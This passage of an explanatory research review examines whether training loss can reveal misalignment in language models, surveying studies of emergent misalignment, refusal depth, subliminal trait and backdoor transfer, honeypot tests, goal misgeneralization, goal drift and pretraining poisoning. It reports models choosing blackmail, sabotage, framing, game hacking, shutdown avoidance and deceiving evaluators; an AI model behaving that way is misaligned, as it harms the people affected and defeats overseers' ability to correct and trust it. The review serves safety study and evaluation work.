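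The likely reason is that the training data and the test overlap. Advice that endangers patients is close to the test's questions about safety and harm, while insecure code is only distantly related to them. Damage to truthfulness, which is less closely tied to the medical task, came later. Seven of the 12 models got worse at TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the six that had a safe checkpoint, the loss had completed 88% of its fall by that checkpoint.

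Whether misalignment appears before or after the loss levels off affects whether stopping early will help, but it makes little difference to whether developers can detect the problem from the loss. In the medical runs, the loss was still falling steeply when misalignment appeared. Developers hope to see a steep fall early in training, so it would have been no more of a warning than a flat curve.

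Companies that fine-tune through an outside service may not be able to stop training early. OpenAI's service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Compared with training at the default rate, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Misalignment that follows the loss

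In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that conduct does track training loss. They reported the loss and compared it directly with conduct. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Sometimes the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off.

They also looked for a way to train a model on the task without making it misaligned. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules and compared the finished models. On 320 questions about harmful topics, models with lower training loss were less aligned (correlation 0.84). On 200 ordinary user questions, the correlation was 0.51.

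On the 320 questions, no model with a lower loss scored more than 1.5 points out of 100 better on alignment than a model with a higher loss. If two models had fitted the advice equally well but behaved differently, some of these gaps should have been much larger. With only 24 questions, the largest gap was 14.4 points, so most of the apparent exceptions were noise from small tests.

For one model and one harmful dataset, the task loss is therefore a good indicator of how much damage training has done. But these models were all badly misaligned, with an average score of 18 out of 100, so the high correlation reflects differences in the degree of misalignment and doesn't show when misalignment begins.

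A developer would also have to know in advance that the data were harmful, because the loss falls on good data too. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones. The same fall in loss can occur with no misalignment, a little or a lot, depending on the text.

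### Sudden turns and order parameters

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with a very small LoRA adapter, in which a single direction captures most of what training adds. They found that this direction turned suddenly during training, when the model's behavior shifted sharply from aligned to misaligned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the turn. Let v(t) be the adapter's vector at step t. The researcher computes the cosine similarity, a measure of whether two vectors point the same way, between

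v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the earlier point is directly behind the current one and the later point is directly ahead, so the cosine similarity is −1. It is 0 for a right-angle turn and +1 for a complete reversal. For example, if the vector goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), the two differences are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.

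Rao and colleagues tried this measure on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They reported the size of the gradients but not the loss. The adapter turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't match the rise in misalignment. Later phases had many smaller turns, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. These results are a problem for the measure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the first-phase turn was measured in a small adapter, while the misalignment rates came from a run that used a larger one.

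The researchers also found a mistake that could affect many studies of this kind. Forty examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, training on bad advice could misalign the model again.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured the change in the model's outputs using order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that distinguishes one phase of a material from another, such as the magnetization of iron, which disappears when the iron gets hot enough. Their order parameters are properties described in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is. A language model scores the answers for each property at successive checkpoints. The researchers can then identify when each property changes and estimate how much of the total change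 in the outputs it explains.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and got worse last, after style and persona had changed. If so, any measure of overall change in a model's outputs will mostly detect changes in style. Changes in other properties of the answer dilute the change in alignment, just as the other tokens in a text dilute the effect of a few important ones on the average loss. An order parameter avoids this because it measures a property chosen in advance.

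### Scoring text that a model should avoid

A developer could detect a change in conduct without relying on the task loss by keeping a set of harmful replies and measuring the model's loss on them after fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares the probabilities that three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model gave to a harmful reply about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The version trained to follow instructions gave the reply a very low probability. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the probability was much higher and close to that of the original base model, so the loss on this reply had fallen. Giordani reports the same pattern on other data.

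Harmful replies are much better for this purpose than good ones. Suppose that one token decides whether a 200-token reply is harmful, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful choice from 0.1% to 20%. These are the effects on the loss, in nats:

| Held-out text | Change at the deciding token | Change averaged over the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | ln(0.999/0.8) = +0.22 | +0.0011 |
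| Harmful replies | ln(0.001/0.2) = −5.30 | −0.026 |

The change on harmful replies is about 24 times as large. The warning sign is a *fall* in loss on text to which the model should assign low probability. Real replies can become harmful in many ways, so a test set would need a wide variety of harmful replies.

Giordani compared finished models, so the result doesn't show how early such a test would give a warning. Wang and colleagues could sometimes use one internal feature, which they associate with a "toxic persona", to predict misalignment before their tests of sampled answers detected it. Probabilities might also reveal a change before bad answers become common.

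Giordani also examined the two datasets with identical insecure code. Before any fine-tuning on them, the instruction-following model had high loss on different tokens depending on whether the user had asked for the flaws. The patterns of loss in the two datasets were unrelated or opposite, and so were the gradients. Splitting the loss by token can therefore distinguish two datasets that contain the same replies, but it doesn't identify which one is dangerous. The opposite patterns may also be partly a product of the method, since Giordani subtracted a mean from the vectors before comparing them. If this was the mean of both datasets together, even a small difference between the datasets would make their vectors point in opposite directions.

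### Safety in the first few tokens

The most useful tokens to score may be the first few. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of safety-trained models and their base models at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones, so safety training had mostly changed how the models began their replies.

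The first few words of a reply often determine the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%.

They then fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful answers and measured the loss at each position. The loss was initially highest on the first few tokens, so those tokens had the largest gradients and their probabilities changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This increase happened well before any plateau in the loss.

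Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of whether the loss can reveal problems, because a developer has no reason to suspect the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on three ordinary tasks, then repeated the training with a constraint that mainly protected the first five tokens. The table compares the results.

| Task | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained | Harmful answers, ordinary (%) | Harmful answers, constrained (%) |
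|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing conversations | 51.7 | 50.1 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Writing database queries | 99.1 | 98.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 41.7 | 37.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

On the first two tasks, the models did almost equally well but differed greatly in how often they gave harmful answers. These are task scores, not losses, but a developer who relied on them would also have missed the difference. The damage isn't inevitable, since a Gemma model whose rate of harmful answers started at 1.8% rose to no more than 2.9% after ordinary training on the same tasks.

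The constraint works by reducing the pull of a training token once its probability has risen above the original model's. The token's gradient gets the weight

w = 2σ(−β × ln(new probability / original probability))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. If a token's probability has tripled, w is 0.2 when β is 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.95 when β is 0.1, the value for all later ones. Training therefore quickly stops pushing on the opening of the reply and continues almost normally on the rest.

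The developer could have detected the damage with a held-out set of refusals, but only by scoring the openings separately. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of each of the first five tokens of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Averaged over 325 tokens, the length of one of Llama's refusals, the rise is only 0.017 nats.

This concentration depends on how developers do the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, at positions 20 to 100 of a reply, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. A developer would have to score more than the opening of a reply from a model trained this way.

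### Traits hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where reading the training data wouldn't reveal a problem, although it could have in the studies of harmful data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes came to share the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

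The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. How general it is remains uncertain. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models. A trait may also fail to pass between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a strong preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

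Unrelated data can pass on more than simple preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes students whose accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in this way. Other students, trained only on numbers, inherited a backdoor (a behavior tied to a hidden trigger) and tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

These results are rates of behavior, so they don't show how the students' losses changed. But the loss on a number sequence measures only how well the student predicts numbers. It should fall as the student learns to imitate its teacher, whether or not the teacher has an obsession. Loss on held-out number sequences would be equally useless as a warning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for treating trait transfer as separate from learning the training task. Its training method greatly reduced the transfer of traits while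 keeping much of the students' improvement in mathematics.

Measuring loss on the right question would detect the trait by definition. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) counts it as subliminal learning when the student becomes more likely to name the teacher's trait in answer to a question such as "What's your favorite color?" A more likely answer has a lower loss. If the probability of "cat" rises from 2% to 20%, the loss on that answer falls by ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

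A developer may struggle to know which question to ask, since a list of numbers gives no reason to ask about cats in particular. Training can also strengthen traits related to the teacher's. In an experiment with 30 colors, it sometimes raised the probability of a related color more than that of the teacher's own. A developer could easily score hundreds of possible preferences, but those scores might not reveal a backdoor.

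### Equal scores, different conduct elsewhere

Anthropic has faced the reverse problem of finding training data that improve a model's conduct in situations the data don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three "honeypots", fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

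They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios (30 million tokens) in which an AI always resisted the temptation. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15%. They do not report losses, but the loss on these examples presumably fell as the model learned to imitate them. If so, a low loss on examples of good behavior did not guarantee that the model would behave well, even in very similar situations.

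Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better, lowering the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with 85 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues then tried a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios.

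The two models had the same honeypot rate, which is a direct test of behavior, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment of conduct. Held-out loss on honeypot scenarios would probably have been lower for the other model, because its training data closely resembled those scenarios.

The same thing happened in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on the honeypots.

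## Goals and consistency across contexts

A short argument explains why a low loss can't rule out misconduct in unfamiliar situations, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and why this matters for goals in particular:

1. A model's loss depends only on its predictions in the contexts that developers sample.
2. Two models can make the same predictions in those contexts and different predictions elsewhere.
3. What goals a model has depends partly on what it would do elsewhere.
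4. So two models can have the same loss and different goals.

The claim about goals is the least obvious. A driver who takes the coast road to work every day may want the fastest route or the best view, and as long as the road offers both, the trips look the same. The two goals differ in what the driver would do if roadworks slowed the coast road. If a goal is instead a state inside the driver, the same trips could still come from different goals, because two models can also differ internally while making the same predictions, as Liu and colleagues' networks did.

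*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in new situations. This does not establish how often that happens, which depends on the situations the training includes and the solutions it tends to find.

### An agent that ran past the coin

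Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the best-known example with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin elsewhere, it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

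Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its intended goal did not. They distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how probable the agent's path is under two explanations, one that averages over agents seeking various goals and one that averages over policies seeking none. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation, while a path where the agent got stuck was more probable under the explanation without goals. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

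A success rate alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may reflect only its skill at staying alive.

The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that ignored the coin would still hit it by accident in roughly half of those levels, so it would miss the coin in only about 1% of all training levels. A developer watching the average reward would hardly notice that 1% loss, but it was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue.

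*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) doesn't require developers to know in advance which levels separate the two goals, but they must be able to train on such levels with a reliable reward for the right goal.

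The original agent's goal is also hard to identify exactly. The agent had two trained components, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases. The same training had taught the two components different wrong goals. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

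The CoinRun agent learned from rewards for its own actions, while a base language model learns to predict what other people wrote. Those people had many different goals, so the model has to learn to write as many different characters, and the goal it acts on may depend on which character the context suggests. Its training text is also far more varied than the agent's levels, which always put the coin at the right-hand wall. These differences make a simple mistake like the agent's less likely in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks is much closer to CoinRun. If programs that pass the tests almost always do what the user wanted, a coding model could learn to pursue either passing the tests or doing what the user wants, and its loss on ordinary text would not show which.

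### Whether simplicity settles the matter

Many functions would fit any training set, and most would give absurd answers on new data. Trained networks usually give sensible answers, so training must favor some functions over others, and many researchers think it favors simple ones. This is a serious objection to arguments that merely count the goals compatible with training. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects one such argument for expecting "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims. The number of possible bad goals is evidence that a model will have one only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal.

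The simplest goal that fits the training may be the wrong one. "Go right" is arguably simpler than "go to the coin", and Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce unintended goals partly because they are often easier to learn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes simplicity as a good assumption on average but a harmful one in shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy feature that happens to accompany the right answer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that even if training favors simple models, this doesn't explain why simple models should generalize well. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, finds discussions of simplicity in this context "often problematically vague".

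Experiments can test how far training narrows an agent's possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not specified which object the agents should choose.

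Their choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the sigmoid function. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each difference in score is 1, so it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest. The agents tended to generalise by shape more than by color, and a model of how their preferences developed during training predicted their choices well.

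This supports the objection, since training narrowed the agents' goals predictably. But the prediction relied on the whole training history. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. An observer who knew only how well an agent performed on its latest task could not have made the same predictions.

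Models trained on the same data can score similarly on ordinary tests but generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the random choices in each run. Accuracy on ordinary test examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On examples such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the successful models used syntax while the others relied on something close to a list of the words, and later work found the two groups in separate low-loss regions of the parameter space.

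*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a milder effect in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three random seeds. Some measures of cognitive bias were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the same wrong goals with every seed. Training can narrow the possible solutions to one or to several, and we can't tell from a good score on familiar examples which one a model has found.

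### Why the loss never compares two answers

Suppose a test set contains the same question in two wordings, c₁ and c₂, each followed by the correct answer y. The average loss on the two answers is

½ × [−ln q(y | c₁) − ln q(y | c₂)]

Each term in the training loss depends on one context, so no term increases when a model's answers to two wordings of the same question disagree. If one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 in both wordings, its average loss is 0.51 nats. A model that gives it 0.9 in one wording and 0.4 in the other has the same average loss, because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6. If there are only two possible answers, the first model gives the correct one the higher probability in both wordings, but the second does so in only one.

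Training can still make a model more consistent indirectly. If the training text answers a question the same way however it is phrased, a model must do the same to reach the lowest possible loss. But Americans who write about the "death tax" are more likely to oppose it than those who call it the "estate tax", so a model has to continue the two phrases differently to predict both groups well. In such cases, lowering the loss makes the model less consistent.

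### Rewording the question

Simple rewording rarely changes recent models' verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each written in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios, with and without written reasoning. With only ten pairs, the true rates could differ from these by about 20 percentage points. The study also changed the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied in three of these without reasoning and in one with it.

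*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a much larger set of dilemmas and found that the stability of verdicts depended heavily on the kind of change. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of verdicts, which is little more than noise, since repeating the identical question changed the verdict 4% to 13% of the time. Telling the story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%. The task format mattered even more, with only 35.7% of verdicts staying the same across three formats.

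Some of these reversals may not be mistakes. A narrator's point of view can affect what a reader infers about the people involved, and the verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. But a change of format carries no moral information, so a developer who tests a model in one format learns less about how it will behave in another than the paraphrase results suggest.

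### Whether one ranking explains a model's choices

A stronger test of consistency is whether a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that they do, and that large language models have "coherent, emergent value systems". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and the fates of different animals. On average, a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices.

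Critics have found patterns that a single ranking can't explain. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports intransitive choices, where a model tends to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper suggests that a model may contain several orderings, each coherent on its own. For example, if a model picks at random among the orderings ABC, BCA, and CAB, it will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A equally often. Allowing for several orderings often improved predictions of new choices. A single ranking can still predict most choices while failing on the few that form cycles.

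Numerical judgments are a harder test of consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $5 for a mug and $8 for a lamp, they should pay $3 to exchange the mug for the lamp. The models' answers departed too far from this pattern for any single utility function to summarise them. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the result is evidence about their consistency, not about their own goals.

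Even a consistent set of stated preferences may not guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its rankings in behavioral experiments and reports a gap between utilities and behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices under uncertainty and found that these described the models' later actions much better than stated preferences did. Coherence also offers limited reassurance, because a model with a perfectly coherent ranking could rank the wrong things highest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require coherence, and that coherence "alone is not informative".

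### Keeping a goal through a long task

A persistent goal is a form of consistency over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested persistence by having models manage a simulated investment portfolio quarter by quarter. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails containing pressure to pursue profit instead, but no order to change its goal. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without this pressure and 60% with it would have a goal drift score of 0.2.

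All four models drifted from their assigned goals. After 30 quarters, scores were 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit. Stronger instructions, which called the assigned goal the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

The models found it harder to switch goals. In another test, they had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right shares when it switched back, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

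Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The models seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own past behavior. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

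In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed almost no drift under 30 quarters of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and bought the right new shares, but kept the old ones.

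How well a model followed its instructions in a simple conflict poorly predicted whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B was better than most at following the developer's instructions over a user's contradictory request, but it drifted easily in other tests. Drift can also depend on the goal itself. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that whether coding agents kept to a constraint depended on how well the constraint matched the model's values, as well as on pressure and how much context had accumulated.

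These studies measured behavior rather than loss, but pattern-matching may connect the two. In ordinary text, a trader who has bought oil shares 30 times will probably buy them again. A model that continues the pattern predicts such text well, so pretraining encourages the habit that seems to cause drift. Later training has to teach the model when to break the pattern. If this explanation is right, a model could get better at prediction without getting better at keeping a goal.

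### Behavior confined to rare contexts

Some behavior appears only in contexts that almost never occur. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of malicious documents in the pretraining data can implant such behavior, and that the number needed hardly depends on the size of the model or its training set. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

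If the number of documents stays the same, their share of the larger training set is about 43 times smaller. Suppose they make up 0.01% of the smaller set, and learning them changes the loss on each of their tokens by 5 nats. By the dilution bound, the average training loss changes by at most 0.0005 nats in the smaller set and about 0.00001 nats in the larger one. The loss on clean held-out text might not change at all. The average therefore becomes even less useful for detecting the behavior as training sets grow, even though the behavior gets no harder to implant. As with the randomly placed coins, a model can learn from examples too rare to affect the average noticeably.

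### Pretraining on text about AI

Ordinary pretraining data may also influence a model's goals. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has learned from them may behave the same way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most text about AI from the training data. For others, they added synthetic news articles, stories and other documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

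The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an evaluator. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. The last column shows the fine-tuned models' average score on seven benchmarks of general ability.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, base model (%) | Misaligned choices, fine-tuned (%) | Average ability score (%) |
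|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 49 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 48 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 45 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 46 |
| Good conduct added at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 47 |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 49 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison. Both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. They differed only in whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the other model. After fine-tuning, the gap was still about 30 percentage points, although the models' ability scores differed by only two points.

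Ability scores are a rough substitute for loss, so this doesn't prove that the two models predicted ordinary text equally well. But both sets of documents covered the same scenarios, and there is little reason to expect one set to improve predictions of unrelated web pages much more than the other. If the two models did predict general text about equally well, a developer comparing their losses on it would have seen almost no sign of the very large difference in their conduct.

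The effect also extended to textbook questions that the researchers had written no documents about. Throughout pretraining, adding documents that showed good conduct lowered the rate of misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, while adding documents that showed bad conduct left it at 40%.

The effects of fine-tuning are harder to explain. The model given text about bad conduct throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the first model may have learned to represent bad behavior more clearly, making it easier for later training to target. They were able to do only one training run for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

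Choosing between two written options is also very different from pursuing a goal. A base model that picks the misaligned option may only be predicting what an AI in a story would do. The models were too weak for the researchers to test them in long tasks. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them showed emergent misalignment, becoming broadly misaligned, including the model that had learned from examples of AIs behaving well.

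## Measures designed to detect structure

Tice and colleagues found the difference in their models' behavior by giving the models thousands of choices. Developers can't easily do that at every checkpoint, so a number computed alongside the loss would be very useful if it changed when a model's plans or goals did.

Such a measure has to detect the change even if few tokens in the test set reflect it. It has to take little enough compute to run many times during training, because a developer can't act on a warning that arrives after the run has ended. It also has to be hard to game. The loss doesn't meet this requirement, because a company can raise a model's loss by rescaling the model's scores. Finally, researchers have to check the measure against behavior. LongPPL partly meets this requirement because it correlates with scores on long-context tasks, but the studies described earlier didn't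 compare it with misconduct.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning on a model's own responses works only if the model sometimes writes a good one to begin with. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often a model gives far too little probability to a response it ought to be able to write. If p is the true probability of a response to a prompt and q is the model's, their coverage profile is

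Cov_N = probability that p/q ≥ N

for responses drawn from the true distribution. It is a failure rate, so lower is better. N stands for a number of attempts. If a response has a true probability of 10% and the model gives it 0.1%, the model needs roughly 100 times as many attempts to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a grader keeps the best.

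KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio ln(p/q), while Cov_N is the share of responses whose log-ratio is at least ln N. Suppose Model A's log-ratio is 1 nat on every response, and Model B's is 10 nats on a tenth of responses and zero on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage failure at N = 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Coverage failure at N = 10 | 0% | 10% |
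| Coverage failure at N = 1,000 | 0% | 10% |

Model A can make up for its error with about three times as many attempts, while Model B would need about 22,000 times as many for a tenth of responses.

A low KL divergence still guarantees some coverage. For any N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

This is close to Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean K can exceed ln N at most K/ln N of the time. The e corrects for responses where the log-ratio is negative. With a KL of 1, the bound on the failure rate is 77% at N = 10 and 11% at N = 22,000, where Model B's rate is 10%.

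The bound is much less useful for long responses, because the KL is a total over all tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a failure rate below 5%, N would then have to be about 10^87.

Real coverage can be far better than this. Chen and colleagues trained small Transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. After training, KL was proportional to path length, but coverage failure didn't depend on length. A few of the graphs were too hard for the models to learn. Each extra layer in those graphs made the KL worse, but coverage counts a failed response only once, however long the path is. Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves KL. Their theory therefore supports using cross-entropy to train models, but casts doubt on using it to compare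 them.

### Lower loss with worse coverage

In another experiment, the loss improved while coverage got worse. Every graph had four valid routes, but the training data used only one of them, which followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied required a calculation involving half the nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on equal numbers of both kinds of graph and a third kind. During fine-tuning, KL fell throughout, while coverage failure fell at first and then rose.

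A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can't tell which rule applies and divides its probability between the two routes.

| Probability given to the common and rare routes | Loss per route (nats) | Correct on first attempt | Correct within 10 attempts | Coverage failure at N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 96.5% | 10% |

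The model with lower loss is better for someone who wants a single answer. The other model is better for someone who can check ten answers, and it may also be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In the actual experiment, KL and coverage predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

On ordinary text, nobody can compute coverage directly, because nobody knows p. The exception is text written by another model whose probabilities are available.

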